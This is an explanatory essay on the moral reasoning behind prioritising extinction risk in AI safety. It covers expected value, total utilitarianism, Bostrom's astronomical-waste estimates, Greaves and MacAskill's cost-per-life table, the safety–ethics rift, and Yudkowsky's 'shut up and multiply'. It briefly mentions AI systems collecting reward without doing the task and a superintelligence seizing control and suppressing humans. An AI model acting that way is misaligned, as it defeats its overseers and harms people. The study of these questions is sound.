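# Utilitarianism, expected value and the priority of extinction in AI safety

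## The moral ideas and the two groups

Many of the people who founded and funded the field of AI safety, which works to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, saw human extinction as a uniquely bad disaster. Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent every life that might have come later. They reasoned that there could be so many of those later lives that even slightly reducing the probability of extinction does more good than almost anything else a person could attempt. This argument, called the astronomical-stakes argument, draws on utilitarian ethics, and a few philosophers, writers and donors applied it to AI from the early 2000s onwards. Another group of researchers, who study the harm that AI systems already do, think the argument is mistaken and often dangerous.

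### Expected value and utilitarianism

The expected value of an act is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over all the outcomes. The philosophers Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) explain it with a lottery ticket in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*. A ticket with a 1% chance of winning £300 has an expected value of 0.01 × £300, or £3. A buyer who goes by expected value alone will pay £2 for the ticket but not £4, even though it will almost certainly win nothing. The same calculation applies to lives. A measure with a 1% chance of saving 300 people saves three lives in expectation, so judged by expected value alone, it is exactly as good as a measure that is certain to save three.

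Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its consequences. A strict consequentialist deciding whether to keep a promise considers only the effects of keeping or breaking it. Utilitarianism is the best-known version, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* lists Jeremy Bentham (1789), John Stuart Mill (1861) and Henry Sidgwick (1907) as its classic proponents. They held that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, with everyone's pleasure and pain counting equally. The slogan "the greatest happiness for the greatest number" is misleading because a classic utilitarian sides with a minority whenever it stands to lose more in total than the majority stands to gain.

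Comparing totals in this way is called aggregation, which means adding up benefits and harms across people, so that many small ones can outweigh one large one. Not every consequentialist aggregates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides classic utilitarianism into eleven claims. Most pairs of these claims are logically independent, so a philosopher can give up aggregation, or the claim that only pleasure is good, and keep the rest. One of the eleven is that whether an act was right depends only on its actual consequences, whatever the agent could have foreseen. That is little help to someone who has to choose before knowing the consequences. Many utilitarians therefore rank acts by expected value instead, a version that *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, calls "expectational".

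### People who might never exist

A utilitarian who adds up well-being has to decide whose well-being to count. If two worlds are identical except that the second contains one more person, who has a happy life and doesn't affect anyone else, is the second world better?

Total utilitarians say yes, because they think one outcome is better than another if it contains more total well-being, including that of people who exist only in that outcome. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree, because they think an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On their view, the woman who would have been happy is not deprived of anything in the first world, because she never exists there, and failing to create her wrongs no one. Greaves and colleagues adapt a slogan of the philosopher Jan Narveson to describe this as caring "about making lives good but not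 about making good lives".

The case becomes practically important when extinction takes the place of the one missing woman. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, and both views can count what those people would lose. Total utilitarianism also counts the loss of everyone who would otherwise have been born afterwards, for as long as humanity might have lasted. Philosophers call the study of such comparisons population ethics, and they have found awkward implications in every answer so far.

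### Existential risk, effective altruism and longtermism

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, introduced the term existential risk in *Existential Risks* (2002). He sorted risks by how many people they threaten and how badly each person would fare. A recession in one country is local and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and an existential risk is global and terminal. He defined an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The category therefore includes more than extinction, since humanity could survive in a permanently stunted state. It excludes a world war with conventional weapons, which Bostrom thought would be horrible, because humanity could eventually recover.

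Bostrom also listed ways that sudden extinction might happen, ranked roughly by how likely he thought they were. A "badly programmed superintelligence" is fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that the world is a computer simulation and somebody switches it off. In his example, people tell a machine far more intelligent than they are to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. A year later he published a paper on the value at stake in the future, which the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* summarises. According to the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk*, he founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, partly to study such risks.

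Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and estimates of cost-effectiveness to decide how to do the most good with their money and careers. According to *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) by William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, seventeen people, including MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord, chose the name by vote on 3 December 2011 while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism. The movement has always had concerns besides extinction. Members have paid for malaria nets and campaigned against cages for hens, and of the 1,843 members who answered a 2017 survey, 41% gave extreme poverty as a top priority and 16% gave AI.

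MacAskill denies that effective altruism is simply utilitarianism. It does not require people to sacrifice their own interests whenever others would gain more, its guiding principles include a warning against reasoning that the end justifies the means, and it leaves open whether the good is just the sum of well-being. Still, effective altruists and utilitarians overlap heavily. In the same survey, 52.8% of respondents leaned towards utilitarianism, 12.6% towards another form of consequentialism and 3.9% towards deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong whatever good they bring about. These figures are rough, because anyone in the movement could choose to answer and MacAskill met one respondent who had misunderstood the term "utilitarianism". They also describe effective altruists in general, most of whom did not consider AI the top priority.

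Longtermism is the newest of the three terms. MacAskill proposed it in 2017, and in a later addition to his post *'Longtermism'* (2019) he defined it informally as the view that making the long-term future go better is one of the main moral priorities today. Strong longtermism is the view that this is *the* main priority. Greaves and colleagues write that in many situations the most important feature of what people do now is its effect on the long-run future. They think this holds even for effects more than a hundred years away, so that earlier effects matter mainly for what they lead to later.

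People can hold some of these ideas without the others. For example, an effective altruist may donate only to malaria prevention, and a parent with no opinion about the distant future may still fear that AI will kill her children.

### Two groups of researchers

The AI safety camp consists of the researchers, funders and organisations whose main concern is catastrophe from advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace its origins to Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer whose essays on clear thinking drew together an online community of self-described rationalists. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published by a group of machine-learning researchers in 2016, turned the philosophers' worry into technical problems, such as how to stop a system from collecting its reward without doing the task and how to supervise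 work too complex for people to check in full.

Much of the camp developed outside university departments. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study of the community, describes how a computer science student might enter it by joining a campus reading group, reading Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, finding the web forums, and taking a job at a technology company to reduce the risk from AI. Career advisers, forecasters and prize competitions belong to the same network, whose members now work in companies, universities and policy organisations. In 2022 a fund backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire, put large sums into the network until his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt that autumn.

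AI ethics scholars focus first on present harms, the harms that deployed AI systems and their production cause to people alive today. They typically study discrimination, surveillance and exploited labour. Two conferences for this research were founded in 2018, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). The scholars' work draws on critical theory and on science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technology. Roytburg and Miller contrast the two groups by how they explain an AI system's failure. Safety researchers often look for a badly specified objective, while ethics scholars look at the institutions that built and deployed the system and at the older inequalities it reproduces.

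Timnit Gebru is among the best-known of these scholars. She co-led Google's ethical-AI team and co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a paper on the risks of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. TIME reports that she lost her job in 2020 after she refused a demand to take her name off the paper. Gebru says Google fired her, while Google says she resigned. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

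Safety and ethics researchers rarely write papers together. Roytburg and Miller used keywords to sort 6,442 papers from twelve conferences, published between 2020 and 2025, into safety and ethics, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group. Keywords are a rough way to sort papers, and 51% of authors with at least two papers had used terms from both lists, so the groups are less separate than the 83.1% suggests. The two groups also seldom engage with each other's work. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to rate how far each of about 3,500 papers engaged with the other field. The model classed 95.4% as disengaged and only 32 papers as openly hostile, and ethics papers were more likely than safety papers to be hostile.

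### The quarrels of 2022 and 2023

The hostility appeared mostly on Twitter, at conferences, in the press and even in public wagers between opposing researchers, which *Measuring the Machine* (2026) recounts. Gebru brought it to general readers in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, which WIRED published on 30 November 2022, within weeks of the FTX collapse. She described effective altruism as an overwhelmingly white and male movement with alarming influence, and accused it of driving a race to build harmful systems in the name of making AI safe.

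Four months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risk, released an open letter, which the philosophy news site Daily Nous reprinted in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023). The letter called on all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Early signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

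The researchers who wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper replied to the letter calling for a pause in DAIR (2023), published on 31 March 2023. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but rejected its priorities. They traced its talk of "powerful digital minds" to longtermism, which they called a dangerous ideology that ignores the actual harm AI systems do. They objected that the letter offered nothing to the workers whom AI companies exploit or the people whose data those companies take. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author who had also led ethical-AI research at Google, told Reuters, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

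Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres later coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven currents of thought, from transhumanism to longtermism, that they think motivate the effort to build human-level AI. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan doubts that the label is very informative about a loosely connected set of people. The same doubt applies to the names of the two groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh consider it an oversimplification to say that all safety researchers are strong longtermists or that ethics scholars detest utilitarianism. Many safety researchers are not utilitarians, and some worry about AI only for the sake of people alive today.

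Even the meaning of "safety" is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simplest definition, which counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that standard, Gebru is an AI safety researcher. Both groups want to prevent harm from the same technology, and both distrust the companies racing to build it. But one group came to rank extinction above every other harm, and the other rejected the reasoning behind that ranking.

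## The argument from the number of future lives

That ranking owes much to a few paragraphs at the end of Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. The first war is clearly worse than peace, and the second is worse still. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He expected most people to choose the difference between peace and the first war, which is correct if only the deaths are counted. With today's population of about eight billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people, and the second would kill only 80 million more. Parfit nevertheless believed that the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

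Parfit was thinking of how long the future could be. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If all of that possible history were a single day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second. The 80 million survivors of the first war could have descendants throughout the remaining time, while the second war would leave no survivors. Parfit therefore assumed that the survivors of the first war might recover. If they never could, that war would also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's later sense of the term, and the difference between the two wars would be much smaller.

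Parfit thought that two very different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians would agree because extinction would destroy most of the happiness there could ever be. Sidgwick had called it the greatest conceivable crime. The other group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world. They would agree because the highest achievements in these areas probably lie in the future. Parfit had special hopes for non-religious ethics, which he thought many people had studied systematically only since about 1960.

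Coghlan, in *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*, takes progress in ethics to be Parfit's primary reason. This goes further than Parfit's passage, which gives the utilitarian reason first and doesn't choose between the two. Still, someone can accept Parfit's comparison because they value progress in ethics, without adding up happiness at all. Coghlan would add literature, law, medicine and the rest of human achievement to the list of reasons.

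Parfit was also surer of the comparison than of any theory behind it, and he admits in the same chapter that he has not found a satisfactory theory of what people owe to future generations. Effective altruists mostly adopted the utilitarian half of his case. According to *Derek Parfit*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, the comparison led many of them to work on extinction risk. The entry attributes the loss entirely to the number of people who would never be born and leaves out the arts and sciences.

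### Bostrom's estimate

Parfit didn't estimate how many people the future could hold. Bostrom did so in his 2003 paper on the value at stake in the future. He began with the light that stars pour into empty space, energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. He then asked how many possible lives humanity loses for each century that it delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the enormous cluster of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. His estimate rests on three rough numbers:

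- The supercluster contains about 10¹³ stars, or ten trillion.
- A computer the size of a planet, drawing on one star's energy, could perform about 10⁴² operations a second. Building it would take an advanced form of nanotechnology that nobody yet has.
- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations a second, or fewer.

Multiplying the first two numbers gives 10⁵⁵ operations a second for the whole supercluster. Dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated human minds running at once. If each mind lives for about a century, each century of delay means about 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly three billion seconds, so Bostrom put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.

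Bostrom repeated the estimate with biological people for readers who doubt that a computer could have experiences. If an average star could support 10¹⁰ people, a little more than the Earth's present population, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would lose more than 10¹³ (ten trillion) lives. This estimate is smaller than the simulated one by a factor of 10¹⁵, but Bostrom thought the exact numbers mattered much less than that they are huge. He had already set aside a speculative figure of 10⁴⁶ lives a century because no known technology comes close to using energy so thoroughly.

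These figures estimate how many people the supercluster could support if somebody settled it. They are not forecasts, since humanity may never try. The absence of these lives also counts as a loss only for someone who, like a total utilitarian, thinks it is worse if a happy life never begins.

### Why safety comes before speed

Bostrom argued that preventing failure matters more than settling the supercluster sooner, because a delay would lose far fewer lives than a failure. He was rejecting the argument for haste that the estimate seems at first to support, which is that bringing settlement forward by a single second would add 10²⁹ lives, more than any charity could.

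Suppose that a settled supercluster would flourish for a billion years. Settling it a year late loses one billionth of that value, while extinction beforehand loses all of it. Cutting the probability of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth 10 million years of flourishing. Since galaxies last for several billion years, Bostrom concluded that a cut of one percentage point in existential risk would justify a delay of over 10 million years. The delays that people can cause last years or decades, so for a total utilitarian even a very slight effect on the risk matters more. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a six-month pause in AI training. If such a pause delayed settlement by six months, it would lose one two-billionth of the future's value, and a total utilitarian should accept it if it reduced the probability of extinction by more than that.

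A later contributor to *Summary thread essays on longtermism chapters* supports Bostrom's ordering with a more general argument. The value of preventing extinction grows with the length of humanity's future, but the value of bringing all progress forward doesn't. Faster progress can match preventing extinction in value only if the value of each year keeps growing exponentially until the end, which the contributor thinks is unlikely over such long periods.

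Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority. He wrote that the utilitarian instruction to maximise expected total well-being could be shortened to "Minimize existential risk!" The Alignment Forum, a website for technical research on AI safety, reproduces this passage in its entry on existential risk. The conclusion holds for people who count possible lives. Someone who cares only about people who exist now, or will exist anyway, has to weigh safety against the chance that people alive today will die before new technology can help them.

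### What the argument assumes

Bostrom addressed the paper to utilitarians but thought that many other people should accept its conclusion, even if they don't believe that happiness is the only good. A life can be valuable for its friendships, its noble character or its appreciation of beauty, and losing 10³⁸ such lives would still be a vast loss. He named two conditions that are enough for the conclusion if the lives would be worth living.

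One condition is aggregation, which means that a person's well-being must not count for less merely because many other people are also happy. Bostrom allowed that this need not hold fully. If variety is part of what makes a world good, the trillionth similar life may add less than the first, but the total will still be enormous as long as some significant part of the good keeps adding up.

The other is that well-being must not count for less merely because it comes later. Economists call such discounting pure time preference, and it is different from discounting a benefit because it may never arrive. Bostrom thought that his conclusion could hold even with some pure time preference. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), the most thorough defence of the argument, states that even a modest positive rate would defeat it. At a rate of 1% a year, an endless future with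 a constant population counts for only about as much as a hundred undiscounted years. A life ten thousand years from now counts for less than 10⁻⁴³ of a life today, so even Bostrom's 10³⁸ lives, at that distance, would together count for less than one life today. Any positive rate compatible with the argument must therefore be tiny or fall towards zero. Greaves and MacAskill say that moral philosophers almost universally favour a rate of zero. Economists are more divided, and 38% agreed in a survey of those with expertise on discounting.

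Bostrom thought he was assuming little in supposing that these lives would be worth living. Most people think typical lives are already worth living, and a civilisation able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. Anyone who expects the future to contain more misery than happiness will draw the opposite conclusion about extinction.

The argument also uses a rule for choosing under uncertainty. No one can guarantee humanity's survival, only make it slightly more likely, and Bostrom valued that improvement by its expected value. Greaves and MacAskill argue that aversion to risk, in the usual sense of giving extra weight to bad outcomes, strengthens the case for such gambles rather than weakens it, because the money goes towards preventing a catastrophe. It is harder to say whether a tiny chance should carry weight in proportion to what is at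 stake, and they regard doubts about this as one of the most serious objections to their view.

### From survival to strong longtermism

In 2013 the philosopher Nick Beckstead argued, from a somewhat wider set of assumptions than Bostrom's, that what matters most is doing what is best for humanity's long-term trajectory, which includes more than survival. Two civilisations might last equally long, one free and prosperous and the other under permanent tyranny, and Beckstead's conclusion gives people a reason to care which comes about. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, cite the opening pages of his work as an early source for the definition of strong longtermism.

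In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published the same year, Bostrom (2013) argued that on many theories of value, not only utilitarianism, even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value. He proposed the "maxipok" rule, which is to maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He also calculated that, even on much more cautious assumptions, cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth as much as saving a hundred million lives. That implies at least 10¹⁶ future lives, which would not require settling space, since ten billion people a century on Earth for a billion years would make 10¹⁷.

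Greaves and MacAskill made these ideas more exact. The core idea of strong longtermism is that the far-future effects of what people do now matter most, and they defined a version of it about value. This version holds that, in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future.

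This definition covers fewer choices than the core idea suggests. Greaves and MacAskill have in mind how a society or an individual should spend money that can go to any cause, and which career an individual should choose. They make no claim about which shop to visit or how to treat a neighbour, and they don't think that preventing malaria does little good. Greaves and Tarsney point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism and leave open whether a more expansive form is plausible.

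To defend the claim, Greaves and MacAskill have to show that people can affect the distant future in a foreseeable way. Most effects seem to fade, or at least become impossible to predict. They call the idea that all effects do this the washing-out hypothesis. They answer it with persistent states, which are conditions that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once reached. Extinction is the clearest case, since humans are very unlikely to evolve again. They think human survival is persistent too, because humanity can expect to last for a very long time despite the risks. If someone can change the probability that the world settles into the better of two such states, the effect won't fade.

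### The size of the future

The argument also requires an estimate of how many lives are at stake. Greaves and MacAskill use the *expected* number, which gives great weight to possible futures with very many lives. Suppose the default expectation is ten billion lives a century for a million years, or 10¹⁴ in all. A 50% chance of no future halves that number, but a 1% chance of a trillion lives a century for 100 million years multiplies it by about a hundred.

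Estimates of the number of future lives vary enormously between scenarios. If humans stay on Earth and last as long as a typical mammal species, about 10¹⁴ people will live in the future. Filling the solar system would allow 10²⁷ lives, and filling the Milky Way 10³⁶, or 10⁴⁵ if digital minds count. Even a 0.01% chance of biological humans filling the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to the expected number, so the result depends mostly on the largest scenario that a person takes at all seriously.

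Greaves and MacAskill believe that any reasonable estimate of the expected number of future lives is at least 10²⁴. They acknowledge that a reader might not want to rest the case on small chances of galactic settlement, so they also calculate with 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴. The lowest number doesn't depend on space settlement or digital minds. Thornley's *Summary*, a short guide to their paper, reaches the same 10¹⁴ from a different starting point, a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts another billion years on Earth with at least ten billion lives a century.

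### The calculation for AI

Greaves and MacAskill compare their far-future projects with insecticide-treated bednets, which protect people from malaria and save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives for each $100. They wanted to compare against the most good that money can reliably do in the near future, and they doubt that anything with rigorous evidence behind it does much better than bednets.

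The AI calculation starts from the risk. When researchers surveyed 352 AI experts, the median estimate of the existential risk from human-level machine intelligence was 5%. Greaves and MacAskill take expert opinion to lie between 1% and 10%, and treat 0.1% over the coming century as a highly conservative figure. They then suppose that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert the catastrophe in 1% of the cases in which it would otherwise happen. The rest follows by multiplication:

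- $1 billion lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000.
- $1 billion is ten million times $100, so each $100 lowers it by 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁷ = 10⁻¹².
- With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, 10⁻¹² of them comes to 10¹², so $100 does as much good as saving a trillion lives.

The same calculation gives a million lives for each $100 if there are 10¹⁸ future lives, and 100 lives if there are 10¹⁴. Even the lower estimate is 4,000 times the figure for bednets. Greaves and MacAskill made similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids. The following table compares the number of lives, or the equivalent value, that $100 saves.

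| Use of $100 | With 10²⁴ future lives | With 10¹⁸ future lives | With 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Bednets, near-future benefit only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If the future is as small as in the last column, AI safety is the only one of the three that beats bednets, but it also has the weakest evidence. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids strike and what it would cost to find the undiscovered ones. For AI safety work, Greaves and MacAskill say there is "no hard quantitative evidence to guide cost-effectiveness estimates". The surveys give some support to the 0.1%, but nothing comparable supports the claim that $1 billion would avert 1% of catastrophes. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill assume that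 the same proportional reduction costs $250 billion, although they call that estimate very conservative, and it is for strengthening health systems in general. This difference in assumed cost accounts for most of AI safety's advantage over pandemic prevention in the table, and a higher assumed risk accounts for the rest.

The calculation also applies to a particular time, when work on the safety of very advanced AI was neglected, as Greaves and MacAskill stressed. In 2020 the Open Philanthropy Project, the only major foundation with a key focus on this work, was spending less than $30 million a year on it. Greaves and MacAskill expected the first donations to achieve the most, because rational donors fund the best opportunities first. They were unsure whether strong longtermism would still be true if the world already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

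The conclusion is hard to escape even for someone who rejects every figure in the table. If no known project beats bednets but research would probably uncover one that does, paying for that research could be a better use of money than buying bednets. A donor could also invest the money until a good opportunity appears. To defeat the argument on practical grounds, a critic would have to show that there is almost certainly no worthwhile way to influence the far future, now or later, and that no research could find one.

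Greaves and MacAskill think that scaling the figures down is approximately right for individuals. A donor with $10,000 can expect to do about a hundred times as much good as a donor with $100, whether she gives to AI safety or to bednets, so the comparison between the two causes is the same for both donors. They also apply the reasoning to careers, using the example of Adam, a graduate who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They conclude that he would do more good in expectation in AI safety.

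### Improving a future that happens anyway

Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways in which an artificial superintelligence, a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, might lock in the course of civilisation. They do not present AI mainly as a danger of extinction. The system might seize control in pursuit of its own goals and kill or permanently suppress human beings. Or an authoritarian government might build it first, use it to dominate the world, and hand over power to a machine with the ruler's values. Such a machine could copy itself indefinitely and would never age. Either way, the world would have entered a persistent state.

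In both stories the future may still be full of minds. A superintelligence could spread through the galaxy because almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, and its workforce might consist of AI systems whose well-being matters. A ruler might also want many human followers. The task is then to make a populous future better. This helps the argument, because someone who doubts that it is good to create happy people can still want whoever does exist to live well. Even someone who expects the future to be bad overall then has a reason to work on AI safety.

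Including the quality of the future also changes which work the argument supports. The expected value of the future is the probability that humanity survives multiplied by how good the future will be if it does. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and would, if it survived, achieve half of the value it could. The expected value is then 45% of the best possible. Eliminating the risk of extinction would raise it to 50%, but raising the share of potential value achieved from 50% to 60% would bring it to 54%. With these numbers, a modest improvement in how the future goes is worth more than complete safety from extinction. Someone who accepts the argument for long-term value may therefore have reason to work on preventing tyranny or on the treatment of digital minds, even if doing so leaves the risk of extinction unchanged.

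The figures in the table come from the 2021 working paper. Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025) included the paper in their edited volume *Essays on Longtermism* (Oxford University Press), a debate between supporters and critics. Greaves and Tarsney quote the same core definition from a 2023 version.

### How much the argument demands

The multiplication that makes $100 so valuable has no built-in limit. If 10²⁴ future lives are at stake, lowering the risk of extinction by one part in a hundred trillion is worth ten billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. Even with 10¹⁴ lives, lowering the risk by 0.01 percentage points is worth ten billion. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that the argument implies humanity should reduce existential risk even if this demands extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude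 that democratic governments cannot base their policy on it. Both are sympathetic to the goal of preventing catastrophes, and Thornley had helped Greaves and MacAskill explain the argument to general readers.

Greaves and MacAskill avoid some of this by making a weaker claim about what people ought to do than about which outcomes are best. They compare near-future projects only with far-future projects that do no net harm in the near future. They also defend a principle that many people who reject utilitarianism could accept. If some of a person's options have far better effects than all the others, require comparatively little sacrifice from her and violate no serious moral constraint, she should choose one of them. Greaves and MacAskill think that giving money to pandemic prevention or AI safety meets these conditions. The principle doesn't justify a government impoverishing its citizens,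 or a researcher lying or stealing, for the sake of billions of future people. A strict total utilitarian, who recognises no such constraints, would need some other reason not to do these things.

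## Scope insensitivity as a moral argument

By Greaves and MacAskill's figures, giving $100 to AI safety could do as much good as saving a hundred lives or a trillion, depending on how many people the future holds. Hardly anyone cares ten billion times as much about a trillion lives as about a hundred. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays brought the rationalists together, thinks people's feelings are at fault. Psychologists had found that concern barely grows with the number of lives at stake, and in essays from 2007 and 2008 he turned this finding into a rule about what people ought to do.

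### What people will pay to save more lives

Scope insensitivity is the tendency of people's concern, or willingness to pay, to grow little or not at all with the number affected. *Scope Insensitivity* (Yudkowsky, 2007) opens with a survey that Desvousges and colleagues published in 1993. The survey asked three groups of people how large a tax increase they would accept to cover oil ponds with nets and save migrating birds from drowning. Each group read a different number of birds that the nets would save. The average answer was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000, so the amount rose by only a tenth when the number of birds rose a hundredfold.

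The most widely accepted explanation, from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, is that people picture a single exhausted bird with oil in its feathers, and that this image affects how much they want to help far more than the number of birds does. Another explanation is that people are paying for the satisfaction of having done something good, which doesn't depend on how many birds there are.

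Yudkowsky, in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), collected similar results for human lives. Carson and Mitchell (1995) found that raising the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water 600-fold, from 0.004 to 2.43 deaths a year per 1,000 people, increased the amount people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. In another experiment, people rated their support for new airport safety equipment from 0 to 20. Their average rating was 10.4 when the equipment was described as "Saving 150 lives" and 13.6 when it was described as "Saving 98% of 150 lives", or 147 lives.

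Economists had a practical reason to argue about the bird study, because governments can use such surveys to put a price on environmental damage. Exxon commissioned and funded the study after its tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled oil off Alaska in 1989. If people's answers don't depend on the amount of damage, a court has little reason to trust them. The economist Richard Carson and others replied that well-designed surveys do find sensitivity to scope. The bird survey's design gives this reply some support, because each person saw only one number of birds. No respondent said that an extra 198,000 birds were worth only eight dollars, and someone who reads about 2,000 birds with nothing to compare them to may not know whether that is a lot.

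Carson's reply weakens the case against the surveys more than it weakens Yudkowsky's argument. The economists' test requires only that people offer more money to save more lives, while Yudkowsky thinks that concern should grow in proportion to the number of lives. People in the drinking-water survey did offer more for the higher risk, but less than the roughly $2,300 that a proportional offer would have been.

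But people have limited incomes, so someone who would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds is not irrational for refusing to pay $8,000 to save 200,000. Better evidence of a mistake comes from cases in which people favour the smaller benefit even though both cost the same, as in the airport experiment. In another case, which Yudkowsky considers the worst example of scope insensitivity he has heard of, two Israeli psychologists asked for contributions to a treatment that would save either one sick child or a group of eight. The total cost was the same, but people gave far more for the one child.

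### "Shut up and multiply"

Yudkowsky describes his own scope insensitivity in *One Life Against the World* (2007). He once turned a stranger's life around with an anonymous blog comment and felt euphoric until the next morning, and he suspects that saving the whole world would feel no better. He agrees that a single human life has unimaginably high value, but adds that two lives have twice as much.

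Yudkowsky argues that when lives are at stake, people have "a duty to maximize, not satisfice". He defends this with a story about two deaf children asleep on a railway line as a train approaches. A man drags one child to safety, then stops and sips a Diet Pepsi. He sees no reason to save the other child because he has already done something of unimaginable value. Yudkowsky thinks everyone can see what is wrong with this, and that a philanthropist makes the same mistake by spending $10 million to cure a disease that affects a hundred people when the same money has an equal chance of curing one that kills 10,000. He says that anyone who knowingly saves one life when they could have saved two is as damned as a murderer, which is a much stricter standard than most effective altruists propose.

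The slogan "shut up and multiply" comes from a January 2008 essay that Yudkowsky later revised as *Feeling Moral*. It begins with a choice between saving 400 lives for certain and taking a 90% chance of saving 500. Most people choose the certainty, although the gamble saves 450 lives in expectation. When the same options are described as 100 certain deaths and a 10% chance of 500 deaths, most people choose the gamble. Yudkowsky concludes that their feelings are responding to the wording, and that a human life is worth far more than anyone's comfort with a plan. He also compares raising $700,000 for one bone marrow transplant with spending the same money on mosquito nets, which could save some 200 children from malaria.

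### From a failure to scale to a rule of proportion

*Scope Insensitivity*, a summary page on LessWrong, the rationalists' main website, calls a measure that saves 200,000 birds "two orders of magnitude more effective" than one that saves 2,000. This is true if effectiveness means the number of birds saved. Whether the first measure is also a hundred times better is a question about value, which surveys of what people will pay cannot settle.

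Let V(*n*) be the value of saving *n* lives. If people's feelings about large numbers are unreliable, V feeling almost flat is no reason to believe that it is flat. Among many possibilities, V might be proportional to the number of lives, so that V(*n*) = *n* × V(1). Or it might be logarithmic, with each tenfold increase in lives adding the same amount of value, so that saving 100,000 lives is five times as good as saving ten. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) found evidence that people value lives on something like a logarithmic scale.

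Both versions give the same advice when the results are certain, because saving more lives is always better. The man on the railway line should save the other child, and the philanthropist should cure the more common disease. The versions differ when someone must choose between a small chance of saving many people and a certainty of saving a few, as in the astronomical-stakes argument. On the logarithmic scale, 10²⁴ lives are only 24 times as valuable as ten, so a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving them is worth almost nothing.

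Yudkowsky therefore needs a reason to prefer the proportional version, and he gives one in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”* (2008). He argues that the value of saving a life doesn't depend on how many other people there are or how well they are doing, so three lives are "one and one and one". If each life adds the same amount, the value of saving lives is proportional to the number saved. He supports the premise by arguing that if one sick child mattered less because seven others also needed help, the billions of other children in the world should make her matter less still.

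His other arguments establish less. He points out that spending $20 on each of five efforts that each save 5,000 lives saves half as many people as spending $100 on one effort that saves 50,000. This is a good reason to judge a series of choices by its total result, but someone who values lives on a logarithmic scale will also choose the 50,000 if they look at the total. People also switch their choice when the same certain outcome is described as 100 deaths instead of 400 survivors. This shows that their reactions contradict each other, but not which reaction is right, since choosing the certain outcome both times would also be consistent.

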